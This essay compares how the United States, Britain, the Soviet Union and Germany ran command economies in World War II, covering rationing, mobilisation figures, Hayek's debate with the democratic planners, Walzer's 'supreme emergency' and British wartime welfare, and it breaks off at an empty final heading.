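# What wartime command economies reveal about societies pursuing a single overriding objective

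## How four governments turned their economies to war

In a command economy, the state decides what farms and factories produce and who gets it, more by order than by price. The Soviet Union already had one when the Second World War began. The United States, Britain and Germany each built much of one between the late 1930s and 1943, because their governments meant to put winning the war ahead of nearly everything else their people wanted. Economists use the term mobilisation for the movement of labour, materials and factories from civilian to war use. They commonly measure it by the share of national income that a country spends on the war. In *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020), Broadberry and Harrison put that share at 50 to 70 per cent for the major economies, and judge this to be about as much as a modern economy of the time could bear.

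An objective is overriding when it takes priority over every other goal it conflicts with. Victory was nearly overriding in all four countries, yet their people had very different diets, freedoms and chances of survival during the war. The four war economies are therefore evidence about what happens to the other things a society values once it puts one goal first.

### Why money alone seemed too slow

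A government at war can in principle buy what it needs. It taxes and borrows, offers high prices for shells and aircraft, and waits for firms and workers to respond. Bates's *The Price System and the War Economy* described this as the main way governments had run earlier wars. Crum, Fennelly and Seltzer's *Direct Controls* (1942) explained to American readers why it would not be enough this time.

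Large military orders set off hoarding, and then even a very high government bid may not bring out more supplies. Some civilian demand hardly reacts to price. Civilian industry, for example, needs so little chromium, nickel or cadmium for its alloy steels that it would keep buying through a sizable price rise. War wages also give consumers more to spend, so the makers of consumer goods compete with the army for the same materials and workers. A machine-tool industry already working at full capacity cannot deliver more in the next few months at any price, so free bidding raises what the government pays without raising output. Owners may also hold back, because a firm that converts its plant to making tanks risks losing its regular customers, and one that builds a new plant for war orders fears having excess capacity afterwards. The public would also resent price swings that enriched some people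 and impoverished others while the army was taking thousands of young men out of their careers, and some of them to their deaths. Several of these frictions would fade with time, but because "wars are fought in the short run", as the three economists put it, a government cannot wait for that to happen.

Taxes had similar faults. A higher income tax reduces spending in general, but a taxpayer may cut back on plentiful goods and still buy a car made of steel the army wants. A steep tax on cars falls on people who need one for work as well as those who want one for pleasure, and the second group is more likely to be able to pay it. Most Americans in 1942 also paid income tax the year after they earned the income, so a higher rate might take a year or more to reduce their spending.

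This argument rested on principle and on the experience of the previous war. No government tried the two methods side by side. The economist Ludwig von Mises, who moved to the United States in 1940, rejected the case for controls altogether and attacked price control and rationing in several wartime books, which Liberty Fund's *Mises on Rationing and Price Controls in WW2* lists. The British record gives him limited support. In an essay in the 2020 collection, Broadberry doubts that many historians would credit Britain's war economy to the smooth working of markets during the war, but suggests that British planners owed more than they realised to the flexible market economy, strong financial centre and capable civil service they had inherited.

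### The main tools

Price control sets a legal maximum price. It holds down the government's bill and keeps a shortage in one market from raising prices in others. On its own, it leaves people with more money than there are goods to buy at the legal price, so they bid in other ways, including on the black market. Rationing deals with this by giving each person a fixed claim on a scarce good, whatever their income. Britain had 50 million ration books ready when it declared war in September 1939. By the spring of 1945, according to Broadberry, rationing covered about half of consumer spending on goods at prewar values.

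The first tool for industrial materials was the priority rating, which determined the order in which a producer filled its orders. The rating on a tank passed down to the firms that made its parts, and then to the steel mill. Ratings worked tolerably while war orders were a small part of the total. Once producers had more top-rated orders than they could fill, they could no longer use the ratings to choose among them, and manufacturers fell into what Crum and colleagues describe as a scramble. The next step was allotment, in which officials estimated the future supply of a scarce material and assigned each user a fixed quantity for a period. By early 1942 the United States was moving from priority ratings to allotment.

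Direction of labour means that officials can order civilians into particular jobs. All four states conscripted soldiers, but their treatment of civilian workers varied. In May 1940 Parliament gave the British government emergency powers over persons as well as property (*If Necessary for Years, If Necessary Alone*, a chapter of the British official history, 1949), and ministers came to budget manpower much as they budgeted steel. The Soviet government had been regimenting its industrial workers before the war and held some two million prisoners in labour camps. Germany used slave labour from the countries it occupied. Among the major Allies, only the United States never directed industrial workers. Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, connects this difference with the great growth in American output and employment.

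Governments still used taxes and loans to pay for the war, but they now also needed them to absorb spending power that would otherwise have put pressure on the price controls. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought it a "dangerous delusion" that rationing and price-fixing could do this alone, according to Phenomenal World (2022), since no government could cover every article that people might buy instead. He proposed to estimate how far total spending would exceed the goods available, which he called the inflationary gap, and to remove the excess through taxes and compulsory savings that the state would repay after the war. In practice governments borrowed heavily. British taxes met only 35 per cent of state spending in 1940, and long-term loans from the British public and institutions covered about 65 per cent of the deficit over the whole war. Soviet taxes met about half of state spending,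 and the value of Allied aid, some borrowing and newly printed money made up the rest. *Industry and the Economy* (Harrison, 2008) estimates that the number of roubles in circulation tripled. In 1943, prices in the unregulated markets where collective farmers sold their own produce reached ten times the prewar level.

### Who gave the orders

In the United States, President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 under the businessman Donald Nelson. The Board ranked orders, distributed scarce materials and stopped production of goods it thought inessential, but it was one agency among several. American officials had studied the failures of the First World War mobilisation for twenty years but, according to *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the American effort, did no better. Harrison's 1988 article describes the first year of war production as almost unregulated.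 Agencies competed with one another and with private firms for factories, and by mid-1942 they had signed war contracts worth more than the national product of 1941. They took about eighteen months to sort out who did what. In May 1943 an Office of War Mobilization under James Byrnes took over general supervision.

Britain ran its economy by committee. Winston Churchill, prime minister from May 1940, managed the military side himself as Minister of Defence, but he did not believe that any one minister could manage civil affairs, because they affected too many interests. Several of the arrangements he tried failed. The Production Executive, set up to allocate materials and labour, met only five times in the second half of 1941 and then lapsed. The Lord President's Committee, a small, fixed group of ministers under Sir John Anderson, was more successful. During 1941 it settled most of the large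 questions about prices, wages, rationing, home consumption and manpower before they reached the War Cabinet. A new Central Statistical Office supplied figures that departments had to accept without argument. *If Necessary for Years, If Necessary Alone* gives some of the credit to these bodies and some to Anderson personally.

Stalin's government set up the State Defence Committee on 30 June 1941, eight days after Germany invaded, and gave it complete power over the state. It met often and informally, sometimes without an agenda. According to the encyclopedia article *State Defense Committee*, it built no administration of its own and worked through the existing ministries, the planning agency Gosplan and envoys with sweeping powers. Among its members, Molotov took personal charge of tanks, Malenkov of aircraft, and Beria of armaments and ammunition. Rule by decree could do some things very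 fast. On the third day of the war Stalin ordered the removal of a rolling mill for tank armour from the Black Sea coast, and by the end of 1941 more than 1,500 enterprises had joined the move to the interior. But each chief drove his own programme, and the output of steel, fuel, power and food on which all the programmes depended collapsed. By the end of 1942 a single Operations Bureau was setting economic priorities. In 1988 Harrison treated this return to orderly administration as the way out of the crisis. Harrison's 2008 chapter argues instead that the economy became more planned because the army was recovering and Allied aid was arriving.

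Rival officials divided control of Germany's war economy. Hermann Göring ran aircraft production and the Four Year Plan, Walther Funk the civilian economy, General Georg Thomas military procurement, and Fritz Todt the armaments ministry, which Albert Speer inherited in February 1942. Speer pressed Hitler for central control of resources but never fully got it. Fritz Sauckel, a protégé of Hitler's secretary Martin Bormann, kept control of labour, and Heinrich Himmler's SS kept resources of its own. In 1988 Harrison inferred from this divided control that Germany had large untouched reserves even at the height of its war effort, in line with an older view that Hitler had planned for short wars and spared civilians economic hardship.

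That view has not lasted. Overy's essay in the 2020 collection reports that German military spending rose from 17 billion marks in 1938/39 to 56 billion in 1940/41, and that consumption per head fell by a quarter between 1938 and 1942, about twice the British fall. By 1998, in *The economics of World War II*, Harrison too had come to place any slack inside the arms industry rather than in German households. Historians still disagree about why such a large effort produced so few weapons before 1942. Overy blames bad planning and constant interference by the armed forces. His critics put more weight on the time firms and workers needed to learn the job.

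### How much went to the war

The figures below come from Harrison's 1998 comparison. GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, given here in billions of dollars at 1990 prices. The Soviet GDP figures are Harrison's corrected versions, because a spreadsheet error inflated those in the printed book.

| | United States | Britain | Soviet Union | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 1938 | 800 | 284 | 359 | 351 |
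| GDP, 1940 | 943 | 316 | 417 | 387 |
| GDP, 1942 | 1,235 | 353 | 274 | 417 |
| GDP, 1944 | 1,499 | 346 | 362 | 437 |
| War share of national income, 1939 | 1% | 15% | no figure | 23% |
| 1940 | 2% | 44% | 17% | 40% |
| 1941 | 11% | 53% | 28% | 52% |
| 1942 | 31% | 52% | 61% | 64% |
| 1943 | 42% | 55% | 61% | 70% |
| 1944 | 42% | 53% | 53% | no figure |
| Largest two-year rise, in percentage points | 31 to 32 (1941–43) | 38 (1939–41) | 44 (1940–42) | 29 (1939–41) |

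The war shares for the United States, Britain and Germany are at current prices, meaning the prices of each year, while the Soviet shares are at constant 1937 prices. The choice can make a large difference. Suppose a country makes 50 guns and 50 loaves, each worth one rouble, so that guns are half of its output. If guns then fall to 60 kopecks and loaves rise to two roubles while production stays the same, guns make up only 23 per cent of output at current prices but still half at constant prices. Current prices reflect how scarce each good has become, while constant prices track physical quantities, which are usually what someone asking about living standards wants to know. In the Soviet Union, weapons did get cheaper and food dearer. For the United States and Germany the two methods give almost the same answer, and Harrison infers that they would for Britain as well.

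Aid between allies complicates the figures. Under Lend-Lease the United States supplied its allies with arms, food and materials, mostly without payment, and an American tank in British hands could appear in the war spending of both countries. Harrison's 1988 article separates what each country used in the war from what it paid for out of its own production. It gives both as shares of net national product, which is smaller than gross product and so makes every percentage higher. In 1943 Britain used 57 per cent and supplied 47 per cent, while the United States used 47 and supplied 53, so Britain was more mobilised by the first measure and the United States by the second. The Soviet Union used 76 per cent and supplied 58. Germany used 76 and supplied 60, but it took the difference from conquered countries rather than receiving it from allies.

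The Soviet shift stands out because the war share rose by 44 points in two years while GDP fell by a third. The American share rose by 31 or 32 points, but in an economy that was growing very fast, so most of the extra war production did not have to come out of what civilians already had.

### How other values could survive

A value other than victory could survive in a war economy in three ways, and much of the argument about these countries depends on distinguishing among the three.

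Sometimes a government protects something because doing so helps it win, as when it feeds munitions workers because hungry people make fewer shells. This instrumental protection lasts only as long as it is useful. A side constraint is a limit that holds even when breaking it would serve the objective, such as a rule against killing prisoners that a government keeps even though it needs their rations for its soldiers. A value may also survive as part of the residual, which is whatever is left for other purposes after the government has taken resources for the objective. The residual can be large simply because the economy is large, without anyone having to defend it.

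By rough estimates from the table, the United States had about 58 per cent of its output left after war spending in 1944, which was more than the whole American economy had produced in 1938. Soviet output outside the war effort in 1942, not counting Allied aid, was less than a third of its 1940 level, though the government also had fewer people to provide for because Germany had occupied so much of the country.

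A government at war may protect civilians because it respects a limit, because it has no need to break one, or because the protection helps the war effort, and these reasons can be hard to tell apart from outside. American workers kept the right to choose their jobs, but the government may never have needed to take it away. Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, wrote that there was "never an actual over-all shortage of manpower". British ministers wanted policies that would make civilian sacrifices "equitable and endurable", in the official history's phrase. They might have owed people equity regardless of the war, but they also needed the sacrifices to be endurable to keep the war going. Only cases in which a protection hindered the war effort can show whether a government would respect it as a limit, and there are few such cases.

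Six values recur in the records of all four countries. Food and health come first, because war threatens them soonest. Consumption covers the rest of what households buy, from clothing to fuel. Choice of work is the freedom to take, refuse or leave a job. Speech and opposition include the power to remove a government, which the House of Commons in effect used in May 1940, during a military disaster. In besieged Leningrad, the security police spent 21 months tracking down one steelworker who wrote leaflets calling for surrender. Equal legal standing means that the law does not sort people by race, nationality or origin, as German policy did from the start. The last value is life, and the war killed 26 to 27 million Soviet citizens.

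### What four countries can show

There are only four cases, and they differ in several ways at once. The United States was rich, democratic and safe from invasion, while the Soviet Union was poor, a dictatorship, and partly under German occupation for more than three years. In 1938 output per head, at 1990 prices, was $6,134 in the United States and $2,150 in the Soviet Union. If Americans ate better and had more freedom, we would expect that from their wealth, their safety or their political system, and we cannot tell from the comparison how much each contributed.

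Harrison concluded in a 1998 survey that detailed controls mattered less than the ability to keep an economy working as a whole under great strain. He recalls that earlier historians ranked the three main Allies by how fully they had mobilised, with the Soviet Union first, Britain second and the United States third. Closeness to the fighting and the degree of central planning both gave the same order, so each seemed a good explanation. Italy and Japan fitted neither explanation. Both remained at a low level of mobilisation through 1943 even as the war turned against them, and Japan's highly centralised controls brought a late surge followed by collapse.

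Comparing Germany with Britain partly separates the effect of income from that of regime, since the two countries had similar incomes per head but different kinds of government. But Britain could also import food and oil from across the world, while the Allied navies limited Germany to overland trade. Germany also took food, goods and people from the countries it conquered. The four economies affected one another, so they can't be treated as separate experiments. American production allowed Britain and the Soviet Union to do more, and German plunder left its victims with less to live on.

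In the Soviet Union especially, a citizen's lack of rights in 1942 cannot all be attributed to the war. In 1937 and 1938, before the war with Germany, the state arrested 1.3 million people in mass operations and executed about half of them, and it had already taken control of the peasants' harvest. Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems because they look at two groups under the same government in the same year, or follow one group as its usefulness to the war changed.

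## The view that one overriding purpose destroys freedom unless it is temporary

Many people in wartime Britain hoped that the state would keep directing the economy after victory, to provide houses and jobs instead of arms. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Friedrich Hayek (1944), an Austrian-born economist at the London School of Economics, warned against this. He thought that a free society could put almost everything behind one purpose for a short time and stay free, but that it would lose its freedom if the arrangement became permanent. If he was right, what happens to a society's other values depends heavily on how long the single purpose lasts.

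### Why a complete plan needs a complete ranking

Hayek argues that a planner cannot use a phrase like "the general welfare" to decide whether the next load of timber should go to houses or to schools. People's welfare depends on a great many things in endless combinations, and no single scale measures it. Anyone who directs a whole economy therefore needs a ranking of needs complete enough to settle every such choice, which Hayek calls a complete ethical code. A market society can do without one because people make most of these choices for themselves, with their own money and time.

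He gives two reasons why no such code exists. The first is that people disagree about many of the choices and have no view on others because they have never had to form one. The second is that nobody can know more than a small fraction of other people's needs, so even the most unselfish planner would rank only the needs they knew about.

People agree on some common aims. Hayek thinks they do so most often when the aim is a means that each of them can use for different purposes. But agreement becomes less likely as the state takes on more tasks. He compares voters who choose planning without agreeing on its ends to people who commit to a journey together before choosing where to go, and who may end up somewhere most of them never wanted to be.

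A parliament cannot be relied on to agree on a plan, even when all its members want one. Suppose it has three parties of equal size, each of which prefers its own plan to no plan, and no plan to either of the others. Each plan then loses to "no plan" by two votes to one. Amending a plan clause by clause does not solve this, because the parts have to fit together, so parliament hands the job to experts. Hayek sees little danger in that when parliament has agreed on the aim and leaves only the details to others, but here the experts would be choosing the aim as well.

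Separate agencies then draw up separate plans, which somebody has to combine, and the public grows impatient with democratic procedure. Hayek found signs of this impatience among his own colleagues, including the socialist Harold Laski, who had asked in 1932 whether a Labour government moving the country towards socialism could risk having the next election undo its work. Hayek argues that the planners end up imposing their own ranking on people who do not share it, that this takes coercion, and that dictatorship is the most effective means of coercion. Jackson's *Freedom, the Common Good and the Rule of Law* traces an earlier version of the claim that planning would destroy civil and political freedom to the American writer Walter Lippmann.

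Hayek also gives a rough threshold for too much control. He thought that a state that directly controls the use of more than half of national income indirectly controls almost everything else. By an official estimate, German public authorities directly controlled 53 per cent in 1928. British war spending alone took more than half from 1941 to 1944. Wartime Britain was therefore well past Hayek's threshold, and his theory needs to include some explanation of why a free country could cross it and later return.

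### Why war is the exception

Hayek bases this view on a comparison between a general and a peacetime economic planner. A general in charge of a campaign has one supreme goal and does not have to weigh independent aims against each other, whereas weighing such aims is most of the planner's job. War temporarily puts the whole society in a position similar to the general's. Hayek therefore exempts "war and other temporary disasters" from his rule against a single overriding purpose, and calls the sacrifice "the price at which we preserve our freedom in the long run". He does not extend the exemption even to ending unemployment, which he agrees is among the most important peacetime aims but does not think should come before everything else.

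The exemption concerns when a society may give up some of its freedom, not whether giving orders is the best way to run a war. According to the Future of Freedom Foundation's *Socialism and War*, Hayek argued in two articles written in the autumn of 1939 that Britain would produce more, even for the war, if it relied on market prices and competition. His political argument can therefore stand even if Crum and his colleagues were right that prices work too slowly in wartime. But it depends on governments giving back their wartime powers, and the economic historian Robert Higgs later argued that they never give all of them back, a claim known as the ratchet.

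The economist Lionel Robbins came to a similar view with more inside experience of planning, having headed the Economic Section of the Cabinet Offices during the war. He had already pointed out in a 1930s essay, reprinted in part in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), that central control "simplifies the form of choice". The choice is simpler because the executive, without prices to show what consumers and producers want, goes by its own valuations and leaves out most people's preferences.

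*The Economic Problem in Peace and War*, Robbins's 1947 Cambridge lectures, explains why planning causes less trouble in wartime. When victory comes before everything else, officials can judge a use of steel by what it adds to the war effort. In peacetime, production is meant to meet the varied wants of individuals, and officials have no comparable test. The success of a planning system in 1943 is therefore weak evidence that the same system would work in 1947.

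Robbins also thought wartime planning had been difficult. The Spectator's *Breaking the Economic Deadlock* (1947), a review of the lectures, quotes his complaint that theories of state action assume administrators with infinite wisdom and "infinite time in which to use it". He had himself sat in committee rooms trying to get snap decisions out of ministers whose minds were on other things. The same difficulty applies to any attempt to run an economy from a committee, even if its members agree about ends. Robbins thought a government could make incomes fairer through taxes and subsidies without suspending the market, so a country that wanted to keep the fairness of wartime rationing did not have to keep the whole apparatus.

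### The democratic planners' reply

Hayek dedicated *The Road to Serfdom* to "the socialists of all parties", many of whom shared his fear of what a government might do with the power needed to impose a plan. Benzecry, Jensen and Smith (2025), in *The Socialists’ Hypotheses and The Road to Serfdom*, find that several of them changed their proposals because of this fear. Some wanted the state to own only key industries. Barbara Wootton, a social scientist and former colleague of Hayek's at the London School of Economics, was willing to leave firms in private hands and have the state direct their owners.

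These writers did not accept that doing without a plan would leave people free to follow their own values. They expected capitalism to concentrate industry in a few hands and the owners to turn their economic power into political power. Hugh Dalton, later a Labour chancellor, wrote in 1935 that citizens who are equal in law "wield unequal power". The economist Evan Durbin thought in 1940 that free enterprise was already giving way to monopoly, with the state's help and under uncoordinated controls. If that was the alternative to planning, somebody would impose a ranking of values in any case, and the public could at least vote a government out. Hayek denied that industry was bound to become concentrated, and much of the disagreement depends on that forecast.

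Wootton made the most careful reply in *Freedom under Planning* (1945). According to The Harvard Crimson's review, *The Bookshelf*, she defined freedom as the ability to do what you want and planning as a public authority's conscious choice of economic priorities. She then took people's freedoms one at a time and asked what planning would do to each. Planners can decide how much steel to make without censoring newspapers or arresting critics. Shoppers can choose freely among the goods on sale even if planners have decided which goods to produce. Planners who need more miners can offer better pay and conditions instead of conscripting them.

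Wootton's method also shows which freedoms planning reduces. The Harvard Crimson identified collective bargaining as the sharpest conflict, because a government that plans production has to plan wages too, which leaves unions much less freedom to bargain over them. The freedom to run a business as one likes also shrinks. But Wootton argued that a society can weigh these particular losses against what it gains, and that they do not lead to the loss of free speech or free elections. In her view, each freedom needs its own defence, which a market economy does not automatically supply. This is the strongest answer to Hayek, because it disputes the step from economic control to the loss of all other freedoms. It is less convincing on what happens when better pay fails to attract enough miners and the plan still requires the coal.

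Durbin replied in the *Economic Journal* in 1945 that Hayek had misunderstood what planning meant. Democratic socialists meant a way of making decisions that took a wider view of their effects and could be revised along the way, not a fixed budget of output for every industry. A government that plans this way does not need a complete ranking of ends, because it can compare a few large alternatives each year, much as Parliament already does when it votes on taxes and spending. Durbin added that British history did not support the prediction that planning leads to dictatorship.

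Some Conservatives made a similar argument. In *The Spectator* (1944), Harold Nicolson recommended Harold Macmillan's *The Middle Way* (1938) as an antidote to Hayek, because Macmillan had argued that a country could organise the essentials of life without adopting full collectivism.

Hayek and Durbin disagreed partly because they meant different things by "planning". Hayek accepted a guaranteed minimum for everyone, and he objected to a stronger form of planning that Durbin said he did not support. They did disagree about whether limited planning stays limited, and the evidence after 1945 is hard to interpret. Labour won that year's election promising to "plan from the ground up", and in 1947 it restored some of the state's power to direct workers, yet elections and free speech continued, which Durbin could fairly count in his favour. But *Problems of 'Socialist Planning'*, a study of Durbin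 and the Labour government, describes planning itself as a casualty of those years. Hayek had said only that a democracy would lose its freedom if it persisted with comprehensive planning, so the survival of democracy under a government that gave up planning does not refute him. It does count against reading his book as a claim that the first steps towards planning lead unavoidably to comprehensive planning and the loss of freedom.

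### How much agreement the war supplied

Hayek and Robbins both assume that war gives people a common purpose clear enough to plan by. Nearly everyone in Britain wanted to win, but people who share that goal can still disagree about whether escort ships or bombers will do more to achieve it, and so about which should get a ton of steel. The shared goal helps because it turns a dispute about values into one about facts, which evidence might settle. But in 1942 the evidence was often poor, and the navy and the air force each had reasons to believe its own evidence.

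The British came closest to agreeing on what to make in the summer of 1940, when they needed fighters within weeks. The government gave a few types of aircraft priority over everything else, and monthly deliveries of new fighters rose from 256 in April to 467 in September. Once the immediate danger had passed, planners had to look years ahead again and face questions they had set aside during the emergency. They could free labour and shipping space by cutting back on tobacco, cinemas, horse-racing and ice cream. But workers cannot give their best for years without any pleasures, so the same cuts might also slow the war effort, and nobody could say exactly how far they should go.

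Choosing between arms and food is harder still. A government can justify extra meat for a coal miner by the extra coal, but it cannot justify a pensioner's ration that way, so it has to decide how much the pensioner's health matters for its own sake. The goal of winning does not determine that, or how rich and poor should share the sacrifice once the army has enough.

The British government could not agree on what victory was for. From August 1940 a committee of the War Cabinet tried to draw up a declaration of war aims, but it struggled to get beyond statements of high moral principle and published nothing. This fits Hayek's remark that people agree most easily on a common end when each can use it for a different purpose. Conservatives and socialists could both want Germany beaten because each hoped to build a different country afterwards.

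In a passage reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Minogue on Freedom*, the political theorist Kenneth Minogue wrote that a free people in an emergency reaches an unusual consensus about priorities, but with "no complete capitulation to an overriding goal". He cited Britain's maintenance of civil liberties as a celebrated example.

If that is right, war and peace differ in degree. Wartime planners also imposed priorities that some people rejected, and people went along partly because they feared defeat and expected the controls to end. This weakens Hayek's claim that planning needs full agreement on ends, since Britain planned with much less agreement than that. But it helps the democratic planners' case only a little, because a peacetime government cannot count on fear of defeat to keep people patient with decisions they dislike.

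### When an emergency could justify overriding a right

Hayek's exception lets a society at war subordinate almost everything to the immediate need, but he says little about what should be exempt. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer took up the hardest part of that question, whether a government may ever deliberately kill innocent people to avoid defeat. He answered that it may, but only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Churchill.

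Walzer requires the danger to be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as Nazi rule over Europe, which threatened to destroy whole peoples and everything decent in their lives. Ordinary military defeat does not qualify. The government must also have no other way of averting the disaster. Walzer thought the British bombing of German cities might have met this test in 1940 and 1941, when Britain had few other means of striking Germany and could well have lost. It no longer met the test once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and a German victory had become unlikely, yet Britain did most of its bombing later.

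On Walzer's account, rights are side constraints that a government may override only when catastrophe is imminent. The victims still have their rights, and a government that overrides them does wrong even when it has to. Walzer's exemption is also much shorter than Hayek's, because it can end before the war does. Rationing and the direction of labour take far less from people than bombing does, so weaker reasons may be enough to justify them. It would still make sense to ask how near the danger was when a government used each wartime power and whether a milder measure would have worked, and to ask again as the danger receded.

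The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in 2004 that Walzer gives states an exemption he cannot consistently deny to anyone else. If a threat to the survival of a political community can justify killing the innocent, a rebel group that believes its people face destruction can claim the same justification. Coady preferred no exemption at all to one so open to abuse. The origin of the phrase "supreme emergency" lends his worry some support. Churchill used it in December 1939 to argue for mining the waters of neutral Norway, months before Germany attacked in the west, and Walzer himself thought he was exaggerating. Walzer's conditions let others check such a claim afterwards, as he did with the later bombing, but during a war the government that wants the exemption usually decides whether it applies.

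## The view that governments protected the people they needed

Richard Titmuss, a British historian of social policy, observed that Britain's government did more for the health and welfare of ordinary people during the Second World War than it had in the 1930s, even though so much of the country's income was going to the war. In *Unfinished Business*, the closing chapter of his official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), he called the change "little short of remarkable".

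One explanation is that ordinary people did well because governments needed them to win the war, which makes the protection instrumental. A government fighting a mass war needs healthy recruits and a full workforce. It also needs people's consent, because hungry workers may strike and soldiers who worry about their families may fight badly. So it pays for the food, medical care and income that keep people fit and willing.

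### From armies to whole populations

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski gave the idea its most general form in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). According to History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he thought that economic power was secondary and that social rank ultimately depended on who could use violence. His military participation ratio is the share of a country's population that it uses for war. When a few armoured horsemen can defeat any number of peasants, the ratio is low and the horsemen can keep most of what the peasants grow. Rulers who need a mass army have to arm the people they tax, which gives them good reason to keep those people content. Andreski therefore expected inequality to narrow as the ratio rose.

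About one person in ten in Britain was in uniform by 1945. That count excludes the munitions workers and railway staff the army needed to fight, so Titmuss used a broader idea of participation. In a 1955 lecture he described how official concern had widened as wars grew. Governments worried first about the number of recruits, then about their fitness. After the South African War of 1899–1902, when nearly half the volunteers in some industrial cities had failed the medical examination, they began to worry about the health of children, who would be the next recruits. By the Second World War they also worried about civilian morale. The historian Jessica Meyer quotes his conclusion that mobilising "virtually the effort of all citizens" led people to demand social justice for everyone, whatever their class or military status.

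Scholars have also drawn a different argument from Titmuss. *Mass Warfare and the Development of the Modern Welfare State* stresses the needs that war creates, such as those of disabled veterans and the families of dead soldiers, which states were well placed to meet. A government with that motive would help people because the war had hurt them, even if they could no longer contribute to the war effort.

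Walter Scheidel, a historian of inequality, found in an essay for Broadberry and Harrison's collection that the richest 1 per cent of households in a dozen countries directly involved in the war lost on average close to a third of their prewar share of income. The loss was about a third in Britain and a quarter in the United States. Scheidel attributes part of this to governments that taxed the rich heavily and controlled rents and profits to win over soldiers and workers. But he also gives other causes. France lost two-thirds of its capital stock, which would have hurt its rich families even without such policies, and the share of income going to the richest also fell in neutral Sweden and Switzerland. The fall in top income shares is consistent with the participation argument but is not strong evidence for it.

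### How Britain shared out its food

Before the war Britain imported more than three-quarters of its wheat and flour, fats, butter, cheese and sugar. Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, put British food imports in 1942 at about half the rate of the war's first nine months. The Ministry of Food had to decide who would go without, and it used three methods, each for different kinds of food.

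The ministry set a flat ration for scarce basic foods, the same amount for nearly everyone. Each household registered with a shop, which received enough stock for its registered customers. The ministry rationed meat by price instead of weight, so a family could choose between a small piece of steak and a larger piece of stewing beef.

Flat rations did not suit foods like tinned salmon or dried fruit, because there was too little to give everyone a regular share and not everyone wanted them. From December 1941 each person also received points every four weeks to spend on any of these foods, in any shop that had them. The ministry set the number of points each food required, raising it when stocks ran low and lowering it when tins sat unsold. Points worked rather like a second currency in which everybody had the same income, though shoppers also had to pay money.

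The government left bread, flour and potatoes off the ration throughout the war. A miner needs far more energy than a clerk, so a flat ration of everything would either have left the miner hungry or given the clerk food to spare. Because bread and potatoes were unrationed and cheap, people with large appetites could fill up on them. By 1943 British farmers were growing about twice as many potatoes as before the war. In March 1942 the government ordered that flour should contain 85 per cent of the grain instead of about 70 to save shipping space, which also made the bread more nutritious.

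On rations typical of the later war years, a couple with children aged eight and three could buy roughly the following each week. Prices are in shillings (s) of twelve pence (d).

| Food | Each person | The family |
|---|---|---|
| Bacon and ham | 4 oz | 1 lb |
| Butter | 2 oz | 8 oz |
| Margarine | 4 oz | 1 lb |
| Cooking fat | 2 oz | 8 oz |
| Cheese | 2 oz | 8 oz |
| Sugar | 8 oz | 2 lb |
| Tea | 2 oz, none for under-fives | 6 oz |
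| Meat | 1s 2d worth, 7d for under-sixes | 4s 1d worth |
| Points foods | 20 points every four weeks | 80 points every four weeks |

The three-year-old could also have a pint of milk a day for 2d instead of the 4½d most families paid in 1940, which saved about 1s 5½d a week. Five school dinners for the eight-year-old cost around 2s. Either parent could eat at a works canteen without giving up coupons. Heavy workers in Britain got most of their extra food from canteens and unrationed bread, but miners and farm workers also had a larger cheese ration.

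The wartime diet was monotonous, with much less sugar, fruit, fish and poultry than before the war. But Harrison and Voth report that average energy intake fell only slightly, from about 3,000 calories a day to 2,800 or 2,900.

Other goods were cut more. Fitzgerald, Kenny and Cermeño (2022), in *Household Behaviour Under Rationing*, find sharp falls in British purchases of clothing and of a broad group of other goods that includes cars, which manufacturers stopped making for private buyers. They also find a substantial fall in the volume of food, probably because bread and potatoes had replaced more expensive foods. Fuel, transport and household equipment were hard to get. Adjusted for price changes, total consumer purchases in 1943 were 76 per cent of their 1939 level. Real household income in 1945 was about the same as in 1938, so families saved much of what they could not spend. A government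 that wanted its people fit for work would cut clothes and cars before calories, but so would any household short of money.

### Milk, dinners and babies

The nutritionist Sir John Orr and others had argued for more than a decade that mothers and children needed more milk. Poor families drank about a third as much as better-off ones, mainly because they could not afford more. In August 1939 the Ministry of Health tried and failed to supply cheap milk through local authorities. A workable scheme would have needed a large Treasury subsidy, which nobody expected to get. On 7 June 1940, days after the evacuation from Dunkirk, a War Cabinet committee approved a subsidised scheme in principle and left the details to the ministers of food and health.

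From July every child under five and every expectant or nursing mother could have a daily pint of milk at less than half price, and the poorest families paid nothing. By September, 70 per cent of the 3.5 million people entitled to the milk were taking it. Nearly 30 per cent of those were poor enough to get it free, a figure that fell to 2 per cent by 1945 as parents found work.

School dinners changed in a similar way. Before the war, only children shown to be both poor and undernourished could have cheap meals at school, and the food was often so bad that self-respecting parents kept their children away. The government began to pay for more and better meals in 1940 and dropped the test in 1941. Schools in England and Wales served 130,000 dinners on a school day in July 1940 and 1.65 million in February 1945, when about one child in three ate at school, up from one in thirty. Children under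 two also received free cod liver oil and blackcurrant syrup from December 1941, when ministers feared that shortages of fruit, butter and eggs would leave them without enough vitamins.

Titmuss thought several motives lay behind all this, and only some fit the participation argument. The "war machine" did need more men and work. Bombs fell on rich and poor alike, so officials could no longer treat help for homeless families as charity for the poor. When mothers and children left the cities in 1939, their condition shocked people who had known little about urban poverty. Titmuss also credited "common humanity", and babies could do nothing for the war effort. The timing favours the participation argument more clearly, because the government found the money in the months when it most feared invasion.

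Titmuss reports that the number of babies who died before their first birthday, per 1,000 live births, rose at first and then fell.

| Year | England and Wales | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| 1936–38 average | 56 | 77 |
| 1939 | 51 | 69 |
| 1940 | 57 | 78 |
| 1941 | 60 | 83 |
| 1942 | 51 | 69 |
| 1943 | 49 | 65 |
| 1944 | 45 | 65 |
| 1945 | 46 | 56 |
| 1946 | 43 | 54 |

He emphasised the 28 per cent drop in infant mortality in England and Wales between 1941 and 1946, which the country had matched only once in a century of records. But 1941 was the worst year of the war for infants, so starting there exaggerates the improvement. Between 1939 and 1945 the rate fell by about 10 per cent in England and Wales and 19 per cent in Scotland, which is still striking for a country under bombardment whose armed forces had taken more than a third of its family doctors.

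### A promise for after the war

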